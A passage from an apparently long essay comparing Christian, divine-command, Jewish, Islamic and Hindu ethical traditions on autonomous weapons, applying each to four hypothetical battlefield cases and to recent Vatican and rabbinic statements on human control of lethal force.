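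A few years after the Battle of Hastings in 1066, Norman bishops imposed penances on the victorious soldiers, even though they had fought for their lawful duke. A man who knew how many he had killed owed a year's penance for each. Archers, who could not know how many they had killed, owed penance for three Lents. The bishops evidently thought that killing unknown men from a distance still left a moral burden on the archer, and a commander who launches an autonomous weapon is in much the same position.

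In Case A, a weapon that followed just-war teaching would hold its fire. Augustine told Boniface, a Roman general, that he owed mercy to a beaten or captured enemy, especially one unlikely to disturb the peace again. The surrender in Case A may not be sincere, which weakens the case for mercy, but Augustine's general rule still applies.

Both options in Case B have equal consequentialist totals and pass the test of double effect. Double effect only establishes which acts are permissible, so it gives no basis for choosing between them. But Walzer's requirement of due care favours waiting, because by waiting the machine can do as much good without killing a bystander.

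In Case C, the machine would probably spare the bather. Augustine also told Boniface that necessity, not his own will, should kill the enemy fighting against him, and the bather isn't fighting anyone. Later just-war writers, however, have often treated every enemy soldier as a legitimate target for as long as the war lasts.

Augustine offers less protection in Case D. He thought a good man could serve under an unjust king and obey any order that was not clearly against God's law, and that any guilt would fall on the king. Francisco de Vitoria, a sixteenth-century Spanish theologian, was stricter: a soldier who is convinced the war is unjust must not fight, whatever his ruler commands. Under Vitoria's rule, a machine that had the facts of Case D would have to refuse. In a real invasion, it would rely on the invader's account of the cause, and if the justice of the war were in doubt, it would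 obey, as Augustine allowed.

### The divine-command machine

Divine command theory holds that God's commands create moral duties rather than just inform people of them. The standard objection, from Plato's *Euthyphro*, is that cruelty would then be right if God commanded it. In Genesis, God commands Abraham to kill his son Isaac, then stops him at the last moment. A machine built on the theory would also have begun to carry out the command.

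Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and computer scientist, proposed with Arkoudas and Bello that a robot should do only what it can prove permissible in a deontic logic, a formal logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden (*Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots*, 2006). In *The Divine-Command Approach to Robot Ethics* (2012), Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor offered a logic of this kind for divine commands, drawing on Roderick Chisholm's logic of requirement and Philip Quinn's formal treatment of divine command theory.

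In simplified notation, the main operators are these:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □p | p is necessarily true |
| ◇p | p is possible |
| p R q | p requires q: if p is the case, it calls for q |
| C p | God commands p |

An act is obligatory if some fact requires it and no other fact overrides that requirement. A promise to meet a friend for lunch requires going, but a car crash on the way may override that requirement. Unlike a promise, a divine command creates a requirement that nothing overrides.

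Two axioms connect the operators. The first is that nothing requires the impossible, so if p R q, then ◇(p ∧ q), where ∧ means "and". The second is that if p requires q and p requires r, then p requires q ∧ r.

Suppose that in Case A a commander orders the machine to shoot the man with his hands up. Let *o* stand for the order and *s* for the shooting, with ¬ meaning "not". The machine could then reason as follows:

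1. *o* R *s*. An order normally requires obedience.
2. C ¬*s*. God commands the machine not to shoot this man.
3. (*o* ∧ C ¬*s*) R ¬*s*. The command still requires holding fire when there is an order to shoot, because nothing overrides it.
4. Suppose that (*o* ∧ C ¬*s*) R *s* is also true. Then the order and the command together would require both shooting and not shooting.
5. That is impossible, and nothing requires the impossible, so the supposition is false. The command overrides the order, and the machine must hold its fire.

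Rabbi Daniel Nevins (2019) remarked in a footnote to *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, a ruling on Jewish law, that no religious reasoning was evident in Bringsjord and Taylor's chapter. The inference above supports his remark, since the proof would work equally well if C meant "the general commands". Bringsjord and Taylor could reply that a logician supplies only the form of an argument and that believers must supply the commands. But on this theory the commands are the whole of morality, and the logic provides no way to determine what they are.

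### Who decides what God commanded

Someone has to write step 2, and the sources from which Christians learn what God commands (scripture, church teaching and conscience) leave plenty of room for dispute. For example, some English Bibles translate the sixth commandment as "You shall not kill" and others as "You shall not murder". The first translation would protect the bathing soldier in Case C, but the second might not.

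Biblical commands can also conflict. In the First Book of Samuel, God orders Saul to kill all the Amalekites, including the children. If a programmer entered this as a standing order alongside a command to spare children, the machine's premises would contradict each other. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the machine could prove that it was permissible to shoot anyone. Theologians avoid the problem by treating the order to Saul as addressed to one king on one occasion. A programmer would have to decide whether each command on the list applies generally or only to its original situation.

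Gaps in the list of commands are dangerous too. On Quinn's theory, an act is permissible if God has not commanded people to refrain from it. To prove that the strike in Case B is permissible, the machine would need assurance that its list was complete. A robot built on Bringsjord's 2006 method would never fire without that assurance, but a robot that had it would be free to do anything the list's author had forgotten to forbid.

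The philosopher Robert Adams defended a modified divine command theory, in which only the commands of a loving God create moral duties. This answers the objection that cruelty would be a duty if God commanded it. But a programmer who used this requirement to remove unloving commands would be relying on his own idea of love.

Whoever compiles the list therefore controls what the machine does. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledged this in 2006 when they called the robot's logic "human-selected". In Case D, a chaplain who opposed the invasion might enter the commandment against stealing and apply it to land, so the machine would not fire, while one who supported the invasion might enter a command to reclaim a holy city. The logic would work with either list. Governments do claim religious backing for their wars. Pope Leo XIV has clashed with the White House over its use of religion to justify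 the war with Iran, according to Gulf Today's *No AI algorithm can make war morally acceptable, says Pope Leo* (2026).

### What the Catholic Church teaches now

On 25 May 2026, Pope Leo published *Magnifica humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal letter on church teaching). He wrote that artificial intelligence needs to be "disarmed" and that no algorithm can make war morally acceptable. He also called just war theory "outdated", as Gulf Today reported. The Trump administration had been appealing to the theory.

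Leo also set limits on how people may use force, which a pacifist would have no need to do, so he does not seem to have turned to pacifism. According to a summary by the US bishops' conference (USCCB), a human being must always be accountable for the use of force through a clear chain of responsibility, and nobody may delegate lethal force to an automated process. Countries must also work together to restrain the arms race and protect civilians and infrastructure. Leo wants responsibility defined at every stage, from a system's designers to the people who rely on it for decisions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican urges strict regulation of artificial intelligence in war* (2026). Christian, Buddhist and Muslim groups expressed much of the same concern in a 2023 statement that called for "urgent united action against killer robots".

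On 30 October 2026, Leo told AI researchers at the Vatican that "machines are tools, not persons" (Arab News, *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*). He opposed giving AI systems legal rights because victims would then confront a "faceless entity" instead of the people responsible. White, by contrast, thinks Kantians should create machines that deserve rights. Leo also warned that a person on a target list could become a "mere data point", according to *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons* in the Catholic newsletter Letters from Leo. He complained that too little was being done about the development of AI, and asked the states due to meet in Geneva to take concrete steps to ban lethal autonomous weapons (Infobae, *El papa exhorta a que adopten medidas concretas para prohibir las armas*, 2026).

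The Holy See, the church's central government, gave that meeting a position paper dated 19 November. Its main claim is that machines can only calculate, whereas moral judgment "involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognizing others as people" (quoted in Payne, *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference*).

Pope Francis said in June 2024 that machines make technical choices between options, while people can also decide in their hearts. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, who represents the Holy See at the UN in Geneva, used this distinction that August, as Kotsur reported in *Святий Престол* (2024), a Ukrainian-language article for Vatican News. On this account, making an ethical decision means considering the values at stake and the duties that follow from them, as well as the results.

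A consequentialist machine would consider only results, but Powers's Kantian machine would test duties and Bringsjord and Taylor's would derive them, so considering duties does not by itself separate people from machines. The Holy See's claim therefore rests on conscience and on recognising others as people. Leo's description of AI helps to explain why he thinks machines lack both. He says they have no body, feel no joy or pain, do not mature through relationships and do not know from within what responsibility means. A machine might apply a rule against cruelty perfectly without understanding what is bad about pain.

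Christian writers disagree about whether a machine could ever be a moral agent. Balestrero said that no set of algorithms, however complex, could reproduce the human capacity for moral judgment, and he denied that autonomous weapons could ever be "morally responsible entities", according to Vatican News (2024). Denison Forum's *Robotic morality?*, a column from an evangelical ministry, reaches a similar conclusion from the idea that morality involves an act of will. DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, is more open to the possibility. She argues that a moral machine would need a body, the ability to learn and adapt, empathy in how it acts and an orientation towards the good. Few engineers would say that a weapon like the Harpy meets these conditions, but a future machine might meet them.

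### Why obeying the laws of war is not enough

A machine that cannot judge might still kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, as Heller expects in some settings. The Holy See answers that obeying the laws of war is indispensable but does not settle the prior question of whether people may delegate lethal force at all. According to a Vatican News report on the paper, republished by the Latin American church network RIIAL, the argument relies on the Martens clause. Under this 1899 provision, people in situations not covered by treaties remain protected by the principles of humanity and "the dictates of the public conscience". An act can therefore be wrong even if no treaty expressly forbids it.

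The appeal to public conscience has the same weakness as Sparrow's argument from convention, which is that people might get used to the weapons. The Holy See would presumably still object to them even then.

The paper also argues that applying the legal rules on proportionality and unnecessary suffering requires interpretation, good faith and prudent judgment, which it calls uniquely human virtues. The Holy See made much the same point at the UN in August 2021, according to Ecumenical News' *Vatican speaks out in 'killer robots' debate at UN*. If this argument is right, a machine can't fully obey the laws of war. That would be a stronger objection than the one about delegation, but evidence could more easily undermine it, because a machine might come to match experienced military lawyers on hard cases.

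The paper also lists practical dangers, including biased data, cyberattacks and opposing algorithms that drive each other into rapid escalation. It calls for a legally binding agreement and, until states have one, a moratorium on developing and using lethal autonomous weapons. The agreement would ban weapons that target people or are likely to cause incidental casualties. The Holy See had called for an immediate moratorium in 2024, and in New York in May 2025 it backed a treaty by 2026 (Holy See, 2025). Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) reports that it repeated its call for a moratorium in February 2026, weeks after the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his forces to build more AI and autonomy into their planning. A moratorium would apply only to states that agreed to it, and states at the November conference agreed only to more talks.

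The Holy See's standard for human control requires the person who authorises an attack to consider its context, its foreseeable consequences and the limits of the system. Operators need a real opportunity to question a recommendation and refuse it. If the pace of operations makes this impossible, the paper treats supervision as nominal. The controls must also keep working when communications deteriorate.

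Under these rules, no machine would decide any of the four cases. In Case A, a person would have to withhold fire, and a machine could help by pointing out the raised hands. In Case B, as under Ulgen's proposal, a person would have to order the strike, so the shelling would continue if the radio link were jammed. In Case C, a person would also decide about the bather, though the Holy See's rules on control do not guarantee that he would be spared. In Case D, human control would not protect the defenders if the person in control supported the invasion. Leo would object there to the war itself.

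### Christian defenders

Outright Christian defences of autonomous weapons are rare, but some Christians are more hopeful about military AI than the Vatican is. In 2019 the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. Its signatories said that AI might reduce the loss of life in war and better protect non-combatants, and that love of neighbour and just war principles should govern its use. They denied that people could pass moral blame to a machine.

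Paul Ramsey, a twentieth-century Methodist theologian, offers the best starting point for a fuller defence of autonomous weapons. He asked what Jesus would have wanted the Good Samaritan to do if he had arrived while the robbers were still beating the traveller. If love for the victim can require force, a Christian should prefer the kind that does the least harm. By that standard, Arkin's robot, which can hold its fire, would treat a surrendering enemy better than a frightened soldier might. It also lacks the vices that Augustine considered the real evils of war, though the people who deploy it may have them.

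A different Christian argument targets the regulators. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the defence software company Palantir, has suggested in lectures that the Antichrist could come to power by promising to save people from dangerous technology. According to Letters from Leo, he has also accused Leo of "working for the Chinese Communists". Thiel's fear of a world government is a reason to be careful about who would enforce a ban, but it doesn't show that letting a machine kill is morally permissible.

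Ramsey's argument bears on that question, most strongly when the radio link fails in Case B. The evangelical statement calls for "human oversight or review" of lethal action, which might allow a commander to authorise the strike in advance and let the machine carry it out alone once the neighbours had left. The Holy See would not accept this, because nobody could stop the machine if a child ran back into the house.

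## Jewish and Islamic law

Judaism and Islam both have detailed legal traditions on war, so an engineer might expect them to be easier to program than the Sermon on the Mount. Jewish law, or halakha, developed from the Bible and the Talmud, a collection of rabbinic debates that took shape by about the sixth century. Islamic law draws mainly on the Quran and on hadith, reports of what Muhammad said and did. Scholars in both traditions reason from cases, such as whether an army may shoot at enemies who shelter behind children, or whether a man may kill an attacker he could have stopped by wounding him.

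Some of this can be translated into code. In his 2019 ruling on artificial intelligence, Nevins sketches an algorithm for self-driving cars. The car should first try to avoid endangering anyone. If it can't avoid a collision, it should sacrifice property to save people. If someone is likely to die whatever it does, it should protect its own passengers while doing what it can for the pedestrian. Yet the same ruling, which the law committee of American Conservative Judaism approved 18 to 0, holds that no autonomous weapon may use lethal force against people without human direction. Nevins's objection to such weapons is evidently not that the rules can't be written down.

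### War and self-defence in Jewish law

Jewish law divides wars into obligatory and discretionary ones. In the code of Maimonides, the twelfth-century philosopher and jurist, obligatory wars include those God commanded against certain biblical peoples and any war to save Israel from an attacker. In a discretionary war, a king fights to enlarge his borders or his reputation, and he needs the consent of a court of 71 judges. Deuteronomy lets a man go home from the army if he has just built a house, planted a vineyard or become engaged, or if he is afraid. The rabbis applied these exemptions only to discretionary wars, so even a bridegroom has to fight in an obligatory one.

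These rules settle who may start a war and who must fight in it, but not how to fight. Nadav Berman (2020) points out in *Jewish Law, Techno-Ethics, and Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the Bible and early rabbinic law contain no systematic treatment of distinction or proportionality. Modern handbooks for religious soldiers in Israel deal mostly with matters like prayer, diet and the Sabbath. Jewish law therefore offers fewer combat rules to program into a weapon than the size of the legal literature suggests.

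A more useful rule for a weapon concerns the pursuer (*rodef*), someone who is chasing another person to kill him. Anyone who can stop a pursuer must do so, by killing him if necessary, and needn't warn him first. But as Nevins stresses, the rescuer must use the least force that will work. According to Maimonides, a rescuer who kills a pursuer he could have stopped by injuring a limb is guilty of bloodshed and deserves to die, though no court may execute him.

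The Talmud applies this limit to the biblical general Abner, who killed a young man named Asahel for chasing him. In the rabbis' retelling, Asahel's brother Joab asks why Abner didn't just wound him. Abner says he couldn't aim well enough. Joab replies that Abner had hit Asahel exactly at the fifth rib. The makers of an accurate weapon could hardly use Abner's excuse. Under the pursuer rule, as in Nathan Wood's argument from necessity, the better a weapon's aim is, the fewer people it may kill.

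The rule fits a hostage rescue better than a war, because soldiers also attack enemies who are asleep, retreating or driving supply lorries, and few of these enemies are pursuing anyone at the time. Many authorities therefore treat war as a separate permission to kill, but they still have to determine how far that permission extends.

### Who answers for a machine's wrongdoing

In Jewish law, a person's agent usually counts as the person himself, so a man can get married or buy a lamb through someone else. The exception is that "there is no agency for transgression". If one man tells another to steal an ox, the thief can't plead that he was following instructions. God had already forbidden theft, and by the Talmud's analogy, a person should obey the master over the student. The man who gave the order is still morally guilty of leading someone into sin, but the legal penalty falls on the thief.

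Nevins concludes that a commander who sends one of today's machines to do wrong is liable for what it does. He reports a similar rabbinic debate about whether a courtyard can be an agent. A person can acquire an ownerless object that lands in his courtyard, but the rabbis asked what happens if the object belongs to somebody else. Ravina held that the exception, which puts the blame on the agent instead of the sender, applies only if the agent itself has a duty to obey the law. Rav Sama held that it applies only if the agent could have refused. A courtyard meets neither condition, so its owner is liable, and today's machines don't meet them either.

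A commander who orders a soldier to shoot a prisoner can shift some of the legal responsibility to the soldier, but a commander who gives the same order to a machine bears all of it.

It is less clear who counts as the sender. Nevins lists the designer, manufacturer, seller and user. The law of damages also offers grounds for limiting liability. Nahmanides, a thirteenth-century Spanish rabbi, wrote that an ox yoked to a plough is like a tool in the farmer's hand, while a loaded donkey walks of its own accord, with only some attention to its driver. Two Israeli rabbis, Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka, think a self-driving car resembles the donkey, which would free its user from much of the liability for an accident.

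Applied to weapons, that reasoning would reward an army for giving its machines more independence. Rabbi Aharon Lichtenstein warned of a similar problem in civil law, where a thief might rob someone through a device so indirect that no rule of liability applied to him. The donkey is also a poor comparison for a weapon that does what its user wanted. Jewish law holds an archer fully responsible for his arrow after it leaves his hand, and a commander who launches a weapon to kill people seems closer to the archer. The donkey comparison is relevant only when the weapon attacks someone its user did not intend to target.

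### Jewish arguments about autonomous weapons

Nevins would prefer that armies not use autonomous weapons that target people. He accepts that keeping a person in charge of every lethal shot may put a side at a disadvantage, but notes that Jewish law demands a great deal of evidence before anyone may kill a person. He also fears, as many secular critics do, that commanders would use the weapons more freely if nobody held them responsible for the results. When discussing cars, he allows a machine to act alone if waiting for a person would lead to deaths. He makes no such exception for weapons, and instead suggests keeping human operators on duty around the clock.

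Berman relies more on the need for a human agent. He starts from Genesis 9:6, "Whoever sheds the blood of man, by man shall his blood be shed", which he takes to require a human to carry out even a murderer's execution. In Deuteronomy, the witnesses against the condemned man must strike first. Berman adds that Jewish law requires a human slaughterer for animals, and infers that it can't be less careful about killing people.

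The last step is weak, because the rules on slaughter determine whether people may eat the meat, not who may kill an animal. The verse from Genesis is about punishing murderers, and an enemy soldier usually hasn't murdered anyone. But the rule about witnesses is clearly meant to make people feel the weight of a death they cause. Berman suggests that the Israeli army should require at least two people to be present whenever it uses attack drones, so that the operator knows this isn't a video game.

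Berman's best argument comes from a story in the First Book of Samuel. King Saul suspects the priests of the town of Nob of helping David, and orders his guards to kill them. The guards refuse, so Saul turns to Doeg the Edomite, who kills 85 priests. Berman says an army needs people who can refuse an order as the guards did, and he doubts that anyone would program a weapon to disobey its own commanders. Arkin's ethical governor is only a partial answer, because two people can override it, as Saul and Doeg could have done.

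Doeg was also human, and he killed the priests after Saul's guards refused. Their refusal mattered only because Saul needed someone's help. A ruler who wanted to kill thousands would need many men like Doeg if he relied on soldiers, but he might need very few if he had autonomous weapons.

Berman and Nevins agree on a good deal, but they disagree about which weapons are acceptable. Berman's dividing line is between defence and attack. He thinks static defensive weapons are permissible and even obligatory, because Jewish law commands self-defence, and he has serious doubts about offensive ones. Nevins separates weapons that attack objects from those that attack people. Both would accept a battery that shoots down rockets. A minefield is on Berman's list of permissible defences, though it kills people without anyone deciding that they should die, so Nevins would presumably reject it. The Harpy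 would probably divide them the other way. It hunts for targets, which makes it offensive, but the targets are radars. (Nevins would have to consider whether anyone was sitting next to the radar.)

Rabbi Shlomo Brody, writing in the journal Sapir in 2023, objects to autonomous weapons because Jewish ethics contains many values and no fixed ranking of them. The values he lists include the dignity of every human being, individual responsibility, loyalty to one's own nation, courage and national honour. He illustrates the problem with a decision Israel faced in September 2003, when the whole leadership of Hamas met in a three-storey building in Gaza. A bomb big enough to destroy the building would probably have killed dozens of civilians. Avi Dichter, the head of the security service Shin Bet, thought the deaths would be proportionate. Moshe Yaalon, the army's chief of staff, disagreed and persuaded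 the prime minister to cancel the strike. A smaller missile hit the third floor instead, but the meeting was on the first floor and everyone escaped.

Both men had a parent who was the only Holocaust survivor in the family. Yaalon said his mother's experience had taught him that Jews must not be killed and must not kill others. Dichter learned that he must never let anyone kill a Jew for being a Jew. Brody doesn't say which of them was right, but argues that no algorithm can settle such conflicts in every situation, and that a machine can't justify its choice afterwards or learn from it as a person should. He calls autonomous weapons amoral rather than immoral, and accepts that their decisions might turn out as well as ours.

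Brody accepts self-driving cars because a driver in an emergency has no time to deliberate anyway. But a soldier who sees an armed figure in a doorway has no more time than the driver. Brody's argument is therefore convincing for a planned strike on a building, but much less so for the split-second decisions armies are most tempted to automate.

Rabbi Mois Navon (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems for Policing*, comes to the opposite conclusion. He grants that a machine can't recognise human worth, so letting it kill people treats them as objects and violates their dignity. But he argues from Jewish legal sources that preserving life and social harmony takes precedence over dignity, and that concern for dignity need not stop armies or police forces from using these weapons. Navon, an engineer with 35 years' experience of designing computers, had already examined whether weapons running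 "moral algorithms" are consistent with dignity on the battlefield in a 2023 essay, which he discussed on AI and Faith's podcast *Autonomous Weapons and Battlefield Dignity*. Berman reports that Rabbi Michael Avraham has also endorsed autonomous weapons.

Navon's ranking of values answers objections based only on dignity, but it doesn't address Berman's worry about refusal, which is greatest in policing. Berman warns that a country that accepts these weapons in its army will find it hard to keep them out of its police, and that a ruler could then turn them on his own citizens. Police can also arrest most suspects without killing them, so the pursuer rule would restrict a police robot more than a military one, even if its designers ignored dignity.

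### The four cases in Jewish law

None of these writers rules on the four test cases, so the verdicts here are inferences from the rules they discuss. In Case A, the machine would hold its fire. A pursuer who gives up the chase is no longer a pursuer, and a trick his comrades played last week doesn't make him one. If he may be faking, the machine can keep its weapon trained on him, which is less force than firing. MacIntosh thought a machine's price might justify letting it defend itself. Berman mentions a rabbinic legend that suggests otherwise, in which the builders of the tower of Babel ignored workers who fell to their deaths and cared only about falling bricks.

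The mortar crew in Case B are pursuers, but the three neighbours are not. Nevins quotes the Talmud's story of a man whose local lord threatened to kill him unless he murdered someone else. The rabbi Rava told him to die rather than kill, and asked, "Why do you think that your blood is redder than his?" Ephraim Oshry, a rabbi in the Kovno ghetto during the Holocaust, qualified this by holding that people may protect themselves even if this leaves others in danger, but may not actively kill others to do it. That favours waiting twenty minutes, because an immediate strike would kill the neighbours. But these are rules for private people, and someone who sees war as a struggle between whole nations could side with Dichter and strike.

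Case C, the bathing soldier, has a close biblical parallel. While King Saul was hunting David, he went into a cave to relieve himself, unaware that David was hiding there. David cut off a corner of Saul's robe but let him live. In the Talmud, David tells Saul that the law would have allowed killing him because he was a pursuer, and Nevins treats David's restraint as a model of using the least force. The bathing soldier isn't hunting anyone, so the pursuer rule gives even less reason to kill him, though the law of war probably permits it.

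In Case D, the invasion would at best be a discretionary war, and the court of 71 that must approve such wars hasn't met for some sixteen centuries. A machine that followed the rule would therefore not protect the invaders. The rule concerns procedure more than justice, since an ancient king with the court's consent could have invaded his neighbour just to gain land. Berman reports Walzer's complaint that "commanded" and "permitted" don't translate into "just" and "unjust". As with the Kantian test, a government could get round the rule by calling its war defensive, because a defensive war is obligatory rather than discretionary.

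### Al-Shaybani's law of war

Muhammad al-Shaybani, a judge who died in 805, wrote one of the most important early works on the Islamic law of war. He belonged to the Hanafi school, now the largest in Sunni Islam. Much of the book, which Majid Khadduri translated into English in 1966, consists of short questions and answers. According to two of the answers, an army may attack at night and may use catapults against a city with women and children inside. A programmer could fairly easily turn many of these questions and answers into conditions in code.

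Early Islamic rules of war include Muhammad's instructions to his commanders not to cheat, break faith, mutilate anyone or kill children. Islamic law also protects women, old men, and people who are blind, disabled or insane, as long as they don't fight. On seeing a woman's body after a battle, Muhammad reportedly said that she would not have been fighting. Abu Bakr, the first caliph, also told his army to leave monks alone.

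The list leaves out most adult men. On the usual reading, al-Shaybani's army could kill an able-bodied man of the enemy population even if he was unarmed, although other jurists protected farmers and hired workers. A machine that followed the list literally would therefore break the modern rule of distinction. Many modern Muslim scholars treat the people on the list as examples of those who don't fight. This reading brings Islamic law close to the Geneva Conventions, but it would require the machine to judge whether a person fights, which is harder than applying the list.

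The rules on fire also need interpretation. Muhammad once told a party of fighters to burn two men if they caught them, but before they left he told them to kill the men some other way, because only God may punish with fire. Yet al-Shaybani allowed an army to set fire to a besieged city. The two rules are compatible if the first is about captives and the second is about fortifications, but programming a weapon never to burn people would rule out attacks that al-Shaybani allowed.

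An ordinary Muslim can grant an enemy safe-conduct, or *aman*, a promise of protection that the whole army must then honour. In one report, a slave attached a safe-conduct to an arrow and shot it into a besieged town, and the caliph Umar ruled that it was binding. When Umar heard that some soldiers were calling out to fleeing enemies not to be afraid, then killing them when they came within reach, he threatened to behead anyone who did this. A machine has no legal standing to make such a promise. But if it broadcast a recorded offer of safety, the offer would presumably bind the army that recorded it, just as the safe-conduct on the slave's arrow was binding.

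### Capacity, intention and worship

Muslim jurists distinguish two kinds of legal capacity. Every human being, even a newborn, can hold rights and owe debts, but only a person of sound mind and sufficient maturity can perform acts with full legal and religious effect. According to a well-known hadith, the pen that records people's deeds does not write for a sleeper until he wakes, a child until he grows up or an insane person until he recovers. A machine has neither kind of capacity, so it can't sin or fulfill a duty.

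This leads to much the same puzzle about liability as in Jewish law. Under the Mecelle, the Ottoman civil code of the 1870s based on Hanafi law, if one man digs a pit in the road and another drives an animal into it, the second man pays because he acted directly. Nobody pays for damage an animal does of its own accord. The person who launches an autonomous weapon has acted directly and is responsible if the weapon is like an arrow, but perhaps nobody is responsible if it is like a stray animal. No classical jurist had to choose between these comparisons, but the arrow seems the better one when the launcher intends the weapon to kill.

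Intention matters even more. Jihad means "struggle", and in classical law it usually refers to war in God's cause, which many jurists treated as an act of worship. Muhammad taught that deeds depend on the intentions behind them. In one hadith, a man killed in battle tells God at his judgment that he died for His sake. God replies that the man fought so that people would call him brave, a motive nobody watching the battle could have seen, and sends him to hell.

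The poet Rumi gives a more demanding example. Ali, Muhammad's cousin, has an enemy at his mercy when the man spits in his face. Ali drops his sword, because if he struck now he would be killing out of anger and not for God. A robot can't fight for God, though Arkin might answer that it has no anger to corrupt it. If killing in war is permissible only as an act of worship, a robot can't kill permissibly.

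That conclusion may be too quick, since nobody expects a weapon to have intentions of its own. Another hadith promises paradise to three people for a single arrow: the man who made it with a good intention, the man who shot it and the man who handed it to him. By analogy, the intentions of the engineer and the commander could be enough. But an archer can do what Ali did and stop before he shoots, while a commander whose weapon is already searching for targets may never get the chance.

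### Military preparation, defence and attack

A Muslim defender of autonomous weapons could cite Quran 8:60, which tells believers to prepare whatever force they can against their enemies. Muhammad explained that "force" meant archery, so the verse can hardly exclude weapons that kill from a distance. If the enemy has autonomous weapons, an army that refuses to build them might be neglecting its duty.

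People have also used this verse to argue for nuclear weapons, and the reply to that argument applies to autonomous weapons too. The verse refers to frightening the enemy, which supports having a deterrent more clearly than using it. A duty to prepare also does not make every weapon lawful. Iranian officials, for example, have long cited a ruling by Ali Khamenei, who became supreme leader in 1989, that nuclear weapons are forbidden.

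Islamic law on who must fight gives some support to a distinction between defence and attack. A campaign into enemy territory is a communal duty, so if enough people take part, the rest are excused. It needs a ruler's authority, and the army must normally offer the enemy terms first. When an enemy invades, defence becomes a duty for everyone able to help. Classical jurists relaxed the usual conditions in that emergency, so a son could fight without his parents' permission. One could argue that a community under attack may use a machine that can't form an intention, much as it may use a wall or a ditch, but that a campaign meant as worship needs human fighters.

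"Offensive" can describe either a weapon or the war it is used in, however. An army defending its country can send weapons deep into enemy territory, and an invader can surround its camps with defensive guns. Mahmud Shaltut, who led the Egyptian university al-Azhar from 1958 to 1963, argued that the Quran allows war only against aggression. On his view, using any weapon, autonomous or not, to start a war is unlawful. That would still leave open whether defenders may use a weapon that searches for people to attack, the kind Berman doubts.

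### The four cases in Islamic law

The verdicts for Islamic law are also inferences, since the classical jurists wrote about catapults and arrows. In Case A, the machine should hold its fire. The Quran tells Muslims to accept peace if the enemy inclines to it, and adds that God will be enough for them if the offer is a trick (8:61–62). Muhammad's companion Usama once killed an opponent who had professed Islam at the last moment, and explained that the man had done so only out of fear of his weapon. Muhammad asked Usama whether he had cut open the man's heart to find out. The case was about conversion, but the point about guessing at motives applies equally to a man with his hands up. Many classical jurists let the ruler execute prisoners later, but all Muslim-majority states have since joined the Geneva Conventions, which protect prisoners of war.

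Early jurists disagreed about situations like Case B. Al-Shaybani allowed an army to shoot at enemies who used children as shields, as long as it aimed at the enemies, and he required no compensation if it hit the children. He thought that otherwise Muslims could never fight, because every city has such people in it. Al-Awzai, a Syrian jurist of the previous generation, said the army should stop shooting if the children were Muslims. He cited a verse about Mecca in which God holds back an attack because there are unknown believers in the city (48:25). In the verse, God says he would have punished the unbelievers if the two groups had been separate, as the two groups in Case B will be in twenty minutes.

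The theologian al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, set a stricter test for killing Muslims whom the enemy was using as shields. The attack had to be necessary, certain to succeed and aimed at a threat to the whole community. Al-Shaybani's rule would let the machine fire at once, but if the three neighbours were Muslims, a strike with a 90% chance of saving ten people would fail al-Ghazali's test, because success would not be certain and the threat would not be to the whole community.

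In Case C, the classical law permits the killing. Al-Shaybani allowed surprise attacks at night, when most of the enemy would be asleep, and had no rule protecting unarmed soldiers. The requirement of right intention counts against the killing, since it is hard to see how killing a man in his bath for almost no advantage serves God's cause. But this requirement restrains the person who gives the order, and a machine could carry out the order just as well if his reasons were bad.

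In Case D, Shaltut's view would forbid the invasion, and everyone ordered to take part should refuse. One hadith describes a commander who lost his temper, had his men light a fire and ordered them to walk into it. They hesitated until his anger passed. When Muhammad heard, he said that if they had gone in they would never have come out, and that people owe obedience only in what is right. The men could tell that the order was wrong without knowing anything else about the war. But if a machine were ordered to fire on anyone who attacks its side's troops, nothing about the order itself would be unusual.

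## Hindu and Buddhist ethics

Muslim jurists ask what a fighter intends, and Hindu and Buddhist teachers pay even closer attention to his state of mind when he kills. Both traditions teach karma, the principle that people's actions affect them later, in this life or a future one. A warrior therefore has to consider what killing will do to him as well as to his enemy. A machine presumably has no future life that killing could affect. The ancient texts contain nothing about autonomous weapons, so applying them to machines requires inference.

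### Dharma and the rules of combat

In Hindu ethics, a person's *dharma* is what is right for that person to do. Much of it depends on class, sex and stage of life. In ancient India, the kshatriyas, or warrior class, had a duty to protect the other classes and to fight when necessary. People who have renounced the world to escape the cycle of rebirth have a different dharma, which requires non-violence towards every creature. Balkaran and Dorn (2022), in *Charting Hinduism's rules of armed conflict*, compare these two kinds of dharma to the strands of a double helix, which belong to one structure but never touch.

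The fullest account of the warrior's duty is in the *Mahabharata*, an epic about a war between royal cousins, the Kauravas, who have taken the throne, and the Pandavas, its rightful heirs. In the epic, a righteous war has to be a last resort. A ruler must first try conciliation, then gifts, then splitting his enemies from their allies.

Both armies agree on rules before the battle. Nobody may strike a man who has surrendered, laid down his weapons or run away, or one who is asleep, eating, grieving or busy fighting someone else. Opponents should also be evenly matched, so a chariot warrior may fight only another chariot warrior. The *Laws of Manu*, an ancient law book, has a similar list that also protects naked men.

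Balkaran and Dorn find that many of these rules agree with the modern laws of war, including the protection of non-combatants and the ban on poisoned weapons. But the epics are often stricter than modern law, which allows ambushes, night attacks and the killing of sleeping soldiers, and lets a fighter jet attack a lone sniper. Some scruples in the epics are hardly practical. One hero says he doesn't like to fight a man with a woman's name or the father of an only son. Balkaran and Dorn suggest that such lines may express an ideal rather than a strict rule.

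If armies took the rule about matched opponents literally, an autonomous weapon could fight other machines but almost never people. But the rule would also ground most bombers and drones, so it is not an objection to autonomy in particular.

The heroes of the Mahabharata break its rules of war. Yudhishthira, who is famous for his honesty, tells his old teacher Drona that Ashvatthaman is dead, referring to an elephant of that name. Drona thinks he means his son and lays down his weapons, and Yudhishthira's side kills him. Krishna, a god in human form who advises Yudhishthira and his brothers, encourages several such breaches and later says that they could not have won without them. A machine that followed the rules would not have done some of the things that won the war.

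### The argument of the Bhagavad Gita

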